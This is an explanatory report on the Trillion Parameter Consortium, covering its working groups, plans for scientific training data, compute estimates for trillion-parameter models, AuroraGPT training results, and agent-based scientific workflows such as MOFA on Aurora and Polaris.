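# The Trillion Parameter Consortium's working groups and technical research agenda

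## The consortium and its working groups

The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) is an international association of national laboratories, supercomputing centres, universities and companies that build and use very large AI models for scientific research. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in Spain and the research institute RIKEN in Japan founded it in 2023. Its working groups do the technical work, and each takes on one task, such as preparing training data, or one field of science, such as biology. *ALCF Resources and Argonne Initiatives in AI for Science* (Martin, 2024) called TPC an "informal, virtual consortium". Its participants work for the member organisations and mostly bring their own projects.

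The consortium's name refers to the number of parameters in a model, which are the adjustable numbers it learns in training. In 2023, only the largest commercial systems came near a trillion. A language model processes text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, it learns to predict tokens across a very large body of data. The result is a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many narrower tasks.

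Pretraining at this size needs a supercomputer because the work grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The Trillion Parameter Consortium's *Generative AI for Science*, slides that seem to come from the first workshop at Argonne in August 2023, counts six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and estimates that pretraining would take one to three months on an exascale machine. Exascale machines perform at least 10^18 operations a second, measured on 64-bit numbers. AI training uses shorter numbers, which the same machines process faster.

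### Goals and size

The founders set three goals in those slides. They wanted an open community of researchers who share methods and tools for building large models. They wanted to start specific model projects at specific sites and coordinate them "loosely (voluntarily)" so that laboratories would not duplicate work. They also wanted a worldwide network of resources and expertise that could train younger researchers.

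The second goal has since become more modest. BigDATAwire's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Has Cleared the Tower* (2025) describes it as "identifying, incubating, and facilitating collaboration" through working groups, conferences and hackathons, and leaves out the specific models at specific sites. The larger ambition still appears elsewhere, such as in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, which gives TPC's aim as openly available language models that rival the largest private ones.

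TPC started with about 150 participants. When it announced itself on 10 November 2023, it had over 500 people from nearly 70 organisations on Slack, according to the SCI Institute's *TPC Announced with Founding Partners*. Martin counted over 1,000 on Slack in October 2024, and BigDATAwire reported over 1,400 participants and 82 active member organisations in March 2025. By May 2026, TPC had 2,000 participants and over 100 organisations, according to its *Accelerating AI for Science and Engineering At Scale*.

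The newest numbers are uncertain. The member list in the same May 2026 slides has 89 entries, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center appears in two of them. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Trillion Parameter Consortium 2026* (2026) also gives the figure of 100 organisations but counts "over 800 active participants". The 2,000 figure probably includes everyone who has ever signed up, and 800 looks like the better guide to how many people take part.

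### Steering and resources

According to BigDATAwire, three bodies steer the work. The executive committee sets high-level policy and oversees membership. It has one leader from each founding institution: Rick Stevens of Argonne, Mateo Valero of Barcelona and Satoshi Matsuoka of RIKEN. A planning and strategy team keeps the calendar, suggests new working groups and helps run the conferences and hackathons. The technical steering group oversees the working groups by setting goals, evaluating progress and watching for duplicated effort. Initial terms last about 12 to 18 months. Charlie Catlett, a computer scientist at Argonne and the University of Chicago, is executive director.

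Any qualified organisation may join, and coordination is voluntary. TPC appears to have no research budget or computing time of its own. BigDATAwire wrote that TPC "has the computational capability to create its own foundational models", citing the fact that member organisations manage nine of the ten fastest supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking, but those machines belong to the members. Argonne National Laboratory's *Trillion Parameter Consortium* describes the exascale platforms as "provided by partners". According to Martin's slides, Argonne's facility takes peer-reviewed proposals from anyone, keeps some hours for its director to award quickly, and lists no programme reserved for TPC.

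The only visible funding is for meetings. Tabor Communications (2025), a publisher of computing news sites, announced a partnership to produce and promote TPC25, the first large all-hands conference, held in San Jose in July 2025. Companies and laboratories sponsor the conferences. AIwire (2025) reported that teams at the TPC25 hackathon could draw on pooled computing credits for Nvidia and Cerebras hardware. Those credits are enough to prototype a software agent over a few days but far too few to pretrain a large model.

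### What a working group does

Between meetings, the working groups use Slack, which Martin's slides call TPC's primary venue for coordination. The channels are grouped under data, models and crosscutting matters, and project teams also have many private channels. Members use Slack to compare new developments, share intermediate results and try to avoid building the same dataset twice.

At a conference, the group runs one or more 90-minute sessions. Members give a few short "lightning" talks about their own work, followed by a discussion. BigDATAwire (2025) counted 30 such slots at TPC25. TPC26, held in Baltimore from 31 May to 3 June 2026, was planned to have 40 sessions in eight parallel tracks, with 500 people expected to attend.

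The consortium also holds hands-on hackathons. Martin's slides list the first as planned for Argonne in October 2024 and another for Helsinki in May 2025, and RIKEN (2025) hosted one in Kobe from 5 to 7 March 2025. The working groups' leads also organise workshops at the big supercomputing conferences. *Call for Submissions* (Emani, 2026) invited one-page descriptions of work for the third TPC workshop at ISC, in Hamburg in June 2026, on subjects such as training frontier-scale models and running synthetic-data pipelines on supercomputers.

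### How the list of groups changed

The November 2023 announcement named three broad work areas: training data, models, and crosscutting matters such as evaluation. Eight working groups met at the European kick-off, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *European Kick-Off of the International Trillion Parameter Consortium* (2024) dates to 19–21 June 2024. The TPC25 programme, in the Trillion Parameter Consortium's *Sessions*, lists a different set of eight. The last column below relies on Argonne National Laboratory's list of the TPC26 events in which its own staff took part, so a dash there does not mean that a group has stopped.

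| Subject | 2023 area | Barcelona, June 2024 | TPC25, July 2025, with leads | TPC26, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and workflows | Data | Data, Training, Workflows and LLM Strategies (DTW) | Data Workflows, Agents, and Reasoning Frameworks (DWARF): Ian Foster, Neeraj Kumar, Robert Underwood, Ravi Madduri | DWARF |
| Architecture and computing speed | Models | Model Architecture and Performance Evaluation (MAPE) | MAPE: Rio Yokota, Murali Emani | MAPE, two sessions |
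| Evaluation | Crosscutting | Skills, Safety and Trust Evaluation (SST) | Model Skills, Reasoning, and Trust Evaluation (EVAL): Franck Cappello, Sandeep Madireddy, Javier Aula-Blasco | Evaluation of LLMs for Science, two sessions |
| Biology | Data | Bioinformatics/Cancer/Drugs (BCD) | Life-sciences track: Arvind Ramanathan, Tom Brettin, Miguel Vazquez, Silvia Crivelli, Heidi Hanson | BOF on biological models and biosecurity |
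| Healthcare | – | LLMs for Healthcare (LLM-HC) | – | – |
| Scientific software | – | Early Experiences Using LLMs for Scientific Software (SOFT) | AI Models for Software Engineering and Development: Anshu Dubey, Valerie Taylor, Pete Beckman | – |
| AI hardware | – | AI Hardware Acceleration Strategies at Scale (HARD) | – | – |
| Education | Crosscutting | Growing and Training the Community (GTAC) | AI Education and Outreach: Valerie Taylor, Jason Haga, Javier Aula-Blasco, Claudio Domenico Arlandini | BOF on workforce |
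| Materials | Data | – | AI for Scientific Discovery in Materials Science (AI4MS): Eliu Huerta, Samuel Blau | AI for Material Sciences, two sessions |
| Earth and environment | Data | – | AI for Digital Earth: Po-Lun Ma | – |

(LLM stands for large language model.)

Only MAPE kept its name throughout. The most revealing change was to the data group's name, which dropped "training" and added "agents", meaning systems in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with software tools or instruments. The hardware and healthcare groups had no separate sessions at TPC25. Other groups probably absorbed them, since chip companies gave talks in the MAPE sessions and the life-sciences track covered biomedical research and healthcare. The consortium also added groups for materials and Earth science.

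Argonne staff held 12 of the 24 lead posts at TPC25, and every group except Earth and environment had at least one Argonne lead.

A "birds of a feather" (BOF) session is a looser thing: a meeting on a topic that may or may not become a working group. TPC25 had ten of them. Six concerned particular uses or techniques:

- models for the electric grid
- models for fusion energy
- high-stakes decisions under uncertainty
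- logbooks and other "living documents" at large facilities
- federated learning, in which several sites train one model without pooling their data
- trustworthiness in scientific machine learning

The other four covered running models as a service at supercomputing centres, energy efficiency, AI as public infrastructure, and reuse of tools from ICICLE, an AI institute funded by the US National Science Foundation. The distinction between working groups and BOF sessions is not firm. A call for TPC25 on the site of ACCESS (2025), a US programme for academic computing, refers to 15 working groups, which must include some of the BOF sessions.

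Model services, grid models and decision support seem to have moved up from BOF status by TPC26, since Argonne's list includes them without the BOF label. Federated learning still has the label, and biology and education now have it too. The list mixes whole sessions with single talks, though, so it is weak evidence that any topic formally gained or lost a working group.

### Six proposed initiatives

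Sharing talks and tools is some way short of building a model together, and after TPC25 the leaders proposed something more ambitious. Trillion Parameter Consortium's *TPC Breakout Descriptions* (2025) sets out six initiatives for the whole consortium:

1. Data and shared compute: a common body of scientific training data, with infrastructure for training and fine-tuning models on it.
2. An open frontier model, trained on that data with the computers of many partner institutions.
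3. An open frontier AI system, which would connect reasoning models to models for particular fields, simulators and experiments. It would begin with the best closed commercial models and bring in the open one later.
4. Software infrastructure for building the model and the system, and for linking them to laboratories and instruments.
5. Challenge applications from science and industry, to drive the work and test it.
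6. An open evaluation suite covering scientific knowledge, reasoning, agent abilities, safety and security.

The third proposal sensibly starts its system on commercial models, so the system can be useful even if nobody ever trains the open frontier model. That model is by far the most expensive item on the list and the one that most needs computing time TPC does not control.

The consortium planned to develop the proposals and then advance them at quarterly hackathons from January 2026. A preparatory meeting in Chicago on 25–26 September 2025 had room for 50 to 60 people, and the Trillion Parameter Consortium (2025) invited only those willing to help lead an initiative. The January meeting was planned for Osaka, alongside the supercomputing conference SCA/HPCAsia. The conference report (SCA/HPCAsia2026, 2026) lists TPC among the co-located events but includes no results from it.

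There is little public information about the six initiatives after that. TPC26 had a session called "Reports from the Field: TPC Collaborations", which would have been a natural place for a progress report. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility described it beforehand as a panel in which the biologist Arvind Ramanathan would join leaders from industry and RIKEN, and did not connect it with the six initiatives. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich (LRZ, 2026) invited teams to the autumn 2026 hackathon to prototype their own ideas or speed up their existing applications with a mentor's help. This is the older kind of hackathon, in which members advance their own projects. None of these organisers reported a dataset, model or evaluation suite from the six initiatives.

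### EuroTPC

EuroTPC is a project to support European participation in TPC. It started on 1 May 2026 and will run for three years with an EU contribution of €1,498,875, according to EuroHPC JU's *New EuroHPC Project to Strengthen Europe's Role in AI for Science* (2026). (EuroHPC JU is the body through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers.) The Barcelona Supercomputing Center leads EuroTPC, and the partners are CSC in Finland, CINECA in Italy, Neovia Innovation in France and LRZ in Germany.

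The project will open a TPC office in Europe and set up advisory boards of experts from EuroHPC's computing centres and from the AI Factories, the EU's support centres for companies and researchers who use AI. It will also write a European roadmap with milestones, investment needs and policy measures, in coordination with InPEx, an international initiative on computing beyond exascale. CSC leads the work on representing Europe in governance, which is a reasonable aim because one American laboratory supplies half of the consortium's working-group leads.

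CORDIS classes EuroTPC as a coordination and support action, which fits its funding of about €500,000 a year across five institutions. That pays for an office, travel and events, but it cannot pay for training a model. EuroTPC may still influence who trains a model and on which machine.

### Crediting results

Because TPC is such a loose association, it easily gets credit for work that its members did alone. The founders recognized this problem in 2023, when their slides called for a clearer division between common efforts, such as data preparation, and specific models, such as AuroraGPT, Argonne's project to train language models for science. TPC's later announcements have not made it clearer who did what. For example, TPC wrote in its call for the Chicago meeting that its groups and hackathons had "catalyzed the acceleration of many individual and multi-institutional projects", but it did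 not name any of the projects.

Credit depends on how a result is connected with TPC:

- (a) Made in TPC's name. The consortium, or a working group acting as one, produced it. The six proposals and the conference programmes qualify.
- (b) A member's project presented in a group's session. Eliu Huerta presented SciCode, a test of research coding, in an EVAL session at TPC25. The talk shows that the group took an interest in SciCode, and the credit for making it belongs to the scientists who built it.
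- (c) A member's project with no stated link. A paper or model from a member laboratory belongs here if nobody has tied it to TPC, even when its authors also lead a working group.

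## Preparing scientific data and training very large models

The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) initially planned to train four language models for science, with 7, 70, 200 and 1,000 billion parameters, on about 30 trillion tokens. The plan appears in its early workshop slides. Their August 2023 date is very probably right, because they mention Llama 2 and Claude 2, which Meta and Anthropic released in July 2023. Practice now differs greatly from the plan.

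The plan for 30 trillion tokens was optimistic even then, because it needed every category to reach its maximum. The planners tentatively allotted 2 to 10 trillion tokens to general text and code, with a question mark beside the 10, and 1 to 5 trillion to each of four scientific groups: biology and medicine, materials and chemistry, physics and astronomy, and climate and environment. These ranges total 6 to 30 trillion.

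### From papers to tokens

The AuroraGPT project offers the most detailed public account of the data work. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes a general corpus, Dolma, of 2 trillion tokens and a target of about 100 million scientific papers. Dolma consists of web pages, code, books, Wikipedia and some open-access papers, according to slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025). At roughly 10,000 tokens per paper, the 100 million papers would supply only about 1 trillion tokens. *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025) gives the data team's goal as more than 20 trillion tokens of scientific text and structured data, so most of that would have to come from databases and instruments.

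Most papers arrive as PDFs, which store where characters sit on a page but not their reading order. Fast text extractors handle simple pages but garble equations and tables, while better ones need far more computing time. Argonne's AdaParse estimates how difficult each document is and picks an extractor to match. Its developers scored the output against publishers' web versions of about 10,000 papers.

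The data working group, DWARF, took up the same problem at TPC25, where Chinmay Sahasrabudhe of Sandia National Laboratories spoke about the limits of optical character recognition on scientific documents. Recognition errors matter more in science than in ordinary prose. For example, losing a superscript turns 10^9 into 109 in a sentence that still reads normally.

The next step is to remove duplicates. One paper may appear as a preprint, a journal article and an entry in two or three collections, so the planners wanted to compare documents across the general and scientific sets as well as within each. The usual method gives each document a short fingerprint, so that similar documents have similar fingerprints, and looks each one up in an index. At hundreds of millions of documents, the index becomes too big. Argonne's LSHBloom replaces it with Bloom filters, compact tables that record whether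 a fingerprint has probably occurred before. Thakur reported that LSHBloom ran 270% faster with the same accuracy. However, an occasional false match causes it to discard a document that had no duplicate.

The team then has to balance the scientific fields in the training data. The planners wanted every stretch of training to draw on all of them, because a model trained on biology first and physics last tends to forget the biology. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) described software that samples each batch from a fixed mixture. Building the index for 2 trillion tokens used to take an hour and now takes about two minutes.

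Repeating text from a small field can give that field a larger share of the training data, but the planners wanted the model to train on each token only one to four times, since more repeats increase the risk that it memorises the text. A field with half a trillion tokens can therefore supply at most 2 trillion training tokens.

### A gene as training text

A model could process billions of letters of DNA without connecting them to any words a biologist would type, so the planners put the words and the data in one record. Their genomics record starts with the organism, the gene's name, identifiers, aliases and location, and a description of its function, followed by the DNA sequence. It then lists the protein's name, identifiers and function, followed by the protein sequence.

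For example, the record for *lacZ*, the gene for an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to split lactose, would start with those names and that description, followed directly by the DNA sequence. A model trained to predict the next token would learn the sequence as the continuation of that text. Papers on lactose digestion use the same words. A question about "the *E. coli* enzyme that splits lactose" would overlap with the start of the record, and the model could continue from there to the identifier or the sequence.

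Long sequences do not fit in a model's context window, so the planners proposed cutting them into pieces and repeating the header on each piece. They noted that this format needed testing on small models, and they also wanted alternatives.

Argonne's later experience counts against the simple version. Thakur warned that models memorise phrases repeated across fixed templates and database dumps, and copying a header onto every piece of a sequence would make this worse. The AuroraGPT team instead asked language models to rewrite database records as prose. The team instructs the model to stay close to the recorded facts and to consider every field, because it otherwise skips some. The instructions also include a point of view, since a virologist and a geneticist want different information from the same entry. Rewriting removes the repetition, but the model can introduce mistakes.

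### What a trillion parameters costs

The planners used a rule of six operations per parameter per token, so training a one-trillion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens would take 3.6×10^25 operations, which they rounded to 4×10^25. They assumed that Aurora, Argonne's exascale machine, could do 2×10^19 operations a second at the low precision used for AI training, so the run would take 2 million seconds, or 23 days. At 10^18 operations a second, the minimum for an exascale machine, it would take 15 months.

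The planners also said they assumed "Chinchilla" scaling, after a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Its result is usually summarized as about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 trillion tokens for a trillion-parameter model. The planners' example has only six tokens per parameter.

Their assumed speed was also optimistic. In *AuroraGPT*, Foster (2024) gave a measured rate of about 180 trillion operations a second for each of Aurora's 127,488 GPU tiles (two per GPU), or 2.3×10^19 operations a second across all tiles for plain matrix multiplication. Foster assumed that real training would reach 40% of that total, or 9.2×10^18 operations a second.

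| Tokens | Operations | At 2×10^19 a second | At 9.2×10^18 | At 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 4×10^25 | 23 days | 50 days | 15 months |
| 20 trillion | 1.2×10^26 | 69 days | 151 days | 3.8 years |
| 30 trillion | 1.8×10^26 | 104 days | 227 days | 5.7 years |

The 9.2×10^18 column is the most realistic, and it still assumes that one project has the whole machine and nothing breaks.

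A mixture-of-experts model takes less computation to train than a dense model of the same size. Many of its layers contain dozens or hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The rule then counts only the parameters that each token uses. If a trillion-parameter model uses 32 billion per token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.8×10^24 operations, about a thirtieth as many as the dense version. At Foster's rate, that would take five days on Aurora. In practice it would take longer, because moving tokens between experts slows the machine down, and the machine must still hold all trillion parameters in memory.

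### MAPE's questions

The architecture group, MAPE, took over the question of whether the trillion-parameter model should be dense or a mixture of experts. In 2024 its leads described their task as finding the best architecture for such a model on scientific data and the best software framework for training it on exascale machines. By TPC25 they had added running finished models efficiently to that task.

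The clearest evidence for mixtures on a TPC member's machine comes from Intel researchers, who do not describe their work as a TPC project. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) compares a dense model and a mixture, both trained on Aurora on the same 4 trillion tokens. The dense model had 1.3 billion parameters. The mixture had 6.9 billion but used only 1.3 billion for each token, so the two needed the same computation. The mixture averaged 67.0% on nine standard tests, against 60.3% for the dense model, and reached the dense model's final average after an eighth of the training. On MMLU, a broad exam, the mixture scored 47.3% while the dense model stayed at chance. Both models are small, but the gap is large enough that training a dense trillion-parameter model now looks like a poor use of a supercomputer.

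MAPE's next problem is how to split a model across processors. Vooturi and colleagues put the memory needed for ordinary training at 16 bytes per parameter or more. A trillion parameters therefore take 16 terabytes, which would fill 250 of Aurora's 64-gigabyte tiles before any data arrived. There are three basic ways to divide the work:

- Data parallelism gives each processor a copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The processors then average the corrections they have computed. Variants save memory by spreading parts of the model's training state across the copies.
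- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of processors some of the layers, and data passes from one group to the next. Processors sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties.
- Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer. Processors have to exchange results at every layer, so it works best within one node, where connections are fastest.

Data parallelism is the easiest form of parallelism to add, but each extra copy of the model makes the batch larger, and beyond a certain point larger batches stop speeding up learning and can destabilise it. This limit conflicts with how supercomputing centres allocate time. Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026) noted in *Production Pre-Training at Scale* that INCITE, a large US allocation programme, expects jobs to fill at least a fifth of the machine, or about 2,000 Aurora nodes. To fill that many nodes, a small model needs a batch so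 large that it harms training.

The choice of framework depends on the hardware. AuroraGPT began with Megatron-DeepSpeed because nothing else ran at scale on Intel GPUs, then moved to the newer torchtitan in 2026. When both frameworks had trained on the same number of tokens, their training loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, differed by only about 0.02. But torchtitan changes quickly. Foreman counted 46 merges of outside changes in seven weeks, and the team tests each merge with a 50-step run that must match the old result exactly.

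### Crashes and silent errors

The planners expected a run of about 150,000 steps to crash 10 to 30 times, and wanted to save a copy of the training state, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. Each crash would waste 500 steps on average, for a total of 3% to 10% of the run. That loss was acceptable, but the estimated number of crashes was too low for the largest machines. Foreman cited Meta's Llama 3 run, which had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs.

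AuroraGPT's training setup makes it easy to recover from failures. A job reserves 522 nodes, trains on 512 and keeps ten as spares. If the log has no new entries for half an hour, a watchdog program kills the run, swaps out a node and restarts from the last checkpoint. The team reports that this happened without human intervention on the evening of "Friday 23 May 2026", though that date was a Saturday. When the whole job ends, another takes its place in the queue.

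Some faults impair training without stopping it. In one AuroraGPT run, the loss fell normally for over 17,000 steps while the model's score on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, stayed at chance. Foreman and colleagues traced this to rounding. The team had stored the main copy of the parameters in a 16-bit format in which the values nearest to 1 are almost 0.01 away. One set of parameters started at exactly 1, and each update was about 0.00002, so rounding erased every update. Storing the main copy in 32 bits fixed the problem. Because the fault had not shown up in the loss curve, the team now runs regular tests during training.

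### Speeds reached on real machines

Two projects shown in MAPE sessions at TPC25 have published measurements. Both belong to members and not to the consortium.

*X-MoE* (Yuan, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for training mixture-of-experts models on Frontier, the AMD-based supercomputer at Oak Ridge. Existing software, written mainly for Nvidia hardware, ran there at under 10% of peak speed. It padded the experts' inputs with zeros and sent a separate copy of a token to each expert that needed it, even when those experts were on the same node. In one test, up to 75% of the tokens sent were redundant. These extra copies slow training on Frontier because links between nodes are eight times slower than links inside them. By reducing both the padding and the duplication, the team could train models of up to 545 billion parameters on 1,024 GPUs, ten times larger than before, and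 up to 1.42 times faster than earlier systems. The team showed that a model of this size could fit on the machine and train faster, but did not produce a finished one.

*AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) describes weather models of 1.3 to 80 billion parameters trained on Aurora. The models process the global weather map in small square windows, and different processors handle different windows, which spreads the work without enlarging the batch. Training on 10,080 nodes sustained 10.21×10^18 operations a second. This is slightly above Foster's assumed rate, so the five-month estimate for a dense trillion-parameter model is plausible for well-tuned code. AERIS also beat the European weather centre's ensemble forecast at medium range and stayed stable out to 90 days.

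Federated training, in which several supercomputers train one model and periodically exchange their changes to it, is less advanced. The TPC25 session covered the computing, networking and policy obstacles to it, including those to training across national borders. Yijiang Li of Argonne spoke there about training across US Department of Energy clusters, and at TPC26 about scientific foundation models on multiple supercomputers. The programmes give no model sizes or speeds for these talks.

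Network speed limits how often sites can exchange models during training. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which would take nearly three minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Sites could therefore exchange models every few hours, but not after every training step.

### What AuroraGPT has trained

AuroraGPT's planned size has shrunk. Converge Digest's *Argonne's trillion parameter Aurora genAI project leverages Intel GPUs* (2023) reported progress on a trillion-parameter model, and TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* said training had begun on 256 nodes. Foster's 2024 list still went up to a trillion parameters. The later project description, Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT*, gives a range of 8 billion to "400 billion or more". The completed models are much smaller. The table combines Foreman's 2025 talk, for the 7-billion-parameter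 model, with the status Foreman gave on 3 August 2026.

| Parameters | Tokens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | complete |
| 2 billion | 4.67 trillion | complete |
| 2 billion | 7.77 trillion | complete |
| 20 billion, on 512 nodes | 605 billion | 13% done |
| 20 billion, on 256 nodes | 159 billion | 3% done |
| 80 billion | almost none | failed by step 14 |

The 80-billion-parameter run failed with three different optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters. Foreman blamed 16-bit arithmetic at that model's width and reported that a slower start and a cap on the size of updates fixed the problem. The 20-billion-parameter model was more encouraging, reaching about 69% on ARC-Easy after 440 billion tokens, ahead of both 2-billion-parameter models trained with the new software. However, Intel's 1.3-billion-parameter model scored about the same after 4 trillion tokens.

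The training data also differed from the 2023 plan more than the model sizes did. The longest run used two public mixes from the Allen Institute for AI, followed by public mathematics and code from Nvidia. The run therefore did not test whether Argonne's 100 million papers, or its database records turned into prose, make a better scientific model.

No trillion-parameter model has come out of TPC. Companies have released several with open weights, which anyone can download. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has a trillion parameters, uses about 32 billion of them per token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the rule above, its training took 3×10^24 operations, about 30 times as many as AuroraGPT's longest run. Smaller firms are also ahead. AI Council's *Trinity* describes a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 17 trillion tokens.

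Lack of computers does not fully explain the gap. The Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus, a dense open model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to twice the computation used for Kimi K2. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training, which used a public supercomputer, Alps, and a modified version of Nvidia's Megatron-LM. ETH Zürich and the Swiss supercomputing centre, which are behind Apertus, belong to TPC, though the model is their own project rather than the consortium's. A TPC member could therefore have supplied the computation to train a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The consortium lacks both a member willing to commit a machine to such a model and a team that has already made smaller ones work.

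### Does science need a bigger model?

Some members doubt that training a very large model would be worth the effort. Karthik Duraisamy of the University of Michigan argued at TPC25 that progress no longer depends on model size, data or extra computing time spent on each answer. In the programme abstract, Duraisamy identified gaps in abstraction, reasoning and contact with reality. A scientific system would need an internal model in which it can try out actions, a way to tell causes from correlations, and constant correction by experiment. Duraisamy also wanted human judgment to be a permanent part of the design.

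Peter Coveney of Argonne and University College London made a more mathematical case in a TPC25 talk, "The Wall Confronting Large Language Models", which shares its title with a 2025 paper by Coveney and the physicist Sauro Succi. They start from the finding that a model's error falls only as a small power of the resources devoted to it. If the power is 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much computation, and cutting it to a tenth takes ten billion times as much. They conclude that no realistic amount of scaling will make these models reliable enough to meet scientific standards.

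The founders' hypothesis, as Foster presented it, was that sufficiently powerful foundation models could drive many scientific uses, directly or indirectly. At TPC25, Rio Yokota, who co-leads MAPE, gave a separate reason: countries should be able to train models that fit their own culture and should not depend on others for the technology.

Results since 2025 have weakened the sceptics' claim about reasoning. At a February 2025 event where laboratory scientists tried commercial models, a Brookhaven physicist used OpenAI's o3-mini-high to derive an exact solution to a previously unsolved problem in statistical mechanics. Thakur quoted the physicist as saying this came "despite quite a few errors" in the model's answers. In July 2025, the month of TPC25, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Much of this progress came from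 training models to reason and giving them more time to do it. Duraisamy had set aside this approach, along with model size.

Coveney's wall is also easier to get around than it looks. The power law describes average error in predicting text, but in mathematics or code a model can make many attempts and keep the one that passes a check, so it can be useful long before it is reliable. Coveney's objection and Duraisamy's point about contact with reality are stronger where the only check is a slow experiment.

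Openness is now a better argument than size for an open frontier model. At TPC25, Jiacheng Liu of the Allen Institute presented OLMoTrace, which usually takes no more than five seconds to find passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. Scientists can use it to see where a claim may have come from. This works only if the developer has kept the training data and lets others search it, but Moonshot AI published Kimi K2's weights without its data.

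## Using models in scientific workflows and research fields

In 2024 the consortium's data group was still preparing for pretraining. Martin lists its subjects as pipelines for curating data, pretraining methods, and building specialist knowledge into models for fields such as chemistry and climate science. Neeraj Kumar of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Ian Foster of Argonne led the group. A year later, both were leads of its apparent successor, DWARF, which mostly discussed ways to use finished models. In DWARF's TPC25 session on scientific data, five of the nine talk titles mentioned agents and only one mentioned data.

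The most likely reason for the change is that models improved. BigDATAwire reported Foster's account of a benchmark on which reasoning models had improved greatly in six months, from the level of a PhD holder working outside their specialty to that of a PhD holder with Google search. Agents also suit a voluntary consortium, because a few people can build one from a model that someone else trained. BigDATAwire's *TPC25 Preview* (2025) described hackathon teams of three who would each build something simple, such as a bot that looks up a paper's identifier.

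### From a request to a result

A scientific workflow is a series of computing or laboratory steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. For example, a chemist looking for a material that captures carbon dioxide might generate candidate structures, simulate whether each one is stable, and calculate how much gas the stable ones absorb. An agent could run the simulation step, detect when no candidates remain, and request more.

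At TPC25, Foster proposed a "thought action fabric" to coordinate agents from hypothesis to analysis. Academy, an open-source Python library for running agents across several computing sites, does part of that job. Kyle Chard of the University of Chicago presented it in a DWARF session. *Empowering Scientific Workflows with Federated Agents*, by Academy's developers Kamatar, Pauloski and colleagues (2025), uses "agent" for any program that acts with some independence on behalf of a user or another agent, whether or not it contains a language model.

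Their largest example is MOFA, a search for metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals made of metal clusters and organic linkers. It works as follows:

1. People write the plan. An AI model generates linkers, a program joins them to metal clusters, and simulations screen the resulting structures. Another simulation estimates how much carbon dioxide the best ones absorb, and the accumulated results periodically retrain the AI model.
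2. Programmers divide the plan among six agents: Generator, Assembler, Validator, Optimizer, Estimator and Database. Each has its own memory, a list of actions that others can request, and loops that it runs without being asked.
3. Academy starts each agent at a suitable site. The Generator and Validator run on Aurora, which has many GPUs per node. The Optimizer runs on Polaris, an older Argonne machine, because the team could not build its chemistry code on Aurora. The other three run on Chameleon, a research cloud with fast processors.
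4. An agent sends a request to another agent's mailbox on a shared server. If the recipient is offline, the message waits. Large files travel separately, and the message carries only a reference to them.
5. The recipient submits a job to the local machine's queue. It adds workers as tasks pile up and can release them when there is less to do.
6. The result goes to the next agent, and the cycle continues until someone stops it.

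Kamatar and colleagues found that a workstation using Academy could send a request to an agent on Aurora and get a reply in 34 milliseconds. The same exchange took 1.2 seconds with Globus Compute, a service for running functions on remote machines, because it had to reload the program's data for every call. Academy also started 3,328 agents in 7.6 seconds. Ray, a popular distributed computing tool, took 3.2 seconds but cannot connect agents at separate sites. All these times are negligible for MOFA, where one Polaris node optimizes fewer than one structure a minute.

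The more useful comparison is with an older version of MOFA that ran as a single job on Polaris. Per node, validation rose from 4.34 structures a minute on Polaris to 10.73 on Aurora, and estimation rose from 1.85 on Polaris to 6.81 on the cloud. Optimization stayed at 0.85 because it used Polaris both times. The gains come from better hardware, and Academy lets one workflow use all three sites. The Optimizer nearly always had a backlog, so faster validation would not have produced more finished candidates without more Polaris nodes.

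### Where it can fail

Supercomputer jobs have time limits. The Optimizer's jobs expired after 60 minutes, and the agent restarted any unfinished calculations in the next job. Losing the agent itself is more serious. Academy has functions for saving an agent's memory to disk, but programmers have to decide what to save and how often.

Access is another weak point, because an agent that can submit jobs can also waste computing time or expose a machine to an outsider. Academy gives every agent its own identity and lets the user revoke it. However, a revoked agent can keep communicating for up to 60 seconds, because the mailbox server caches each approval for that long. Permissions also control only whether an agent can communicate at all.

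The worst failures occurred when the team let language models try to improve designs and choose which simulations to run. The tools and their settings were numerous, often poorly documented and only subtly different from each other. The models set some of the tools up wrongly, and the simulations then "ran without errors but produced incorrect results". The team went back to writing the tools and the plan by hand.

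Models have improved a lot since that 2025 test, so it is weak evidence of what they can do now. But poor documentation would still cause errors even with a better model, and a plausible wrong number is much harder to notice than a crash. DWARF seems to recognize the problem. Its TPC25 talks included one by Amal Gueroudji of Argonne National Laboratory on the reliability of agentic workflows. Argonne listed a TPC26 talk by Robert Underwood, another DWARF lead, on best practices for scientific workflows.

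### Models as a shared service

An agent that uses a language model may call it thousands of times, so it needs a model that is always running. Supercomputing centres are badly set up for this because their schedulers make jobs wait in a queue, which is fine for a simulation that runs all night but not for a question that takes three seconds to answer.

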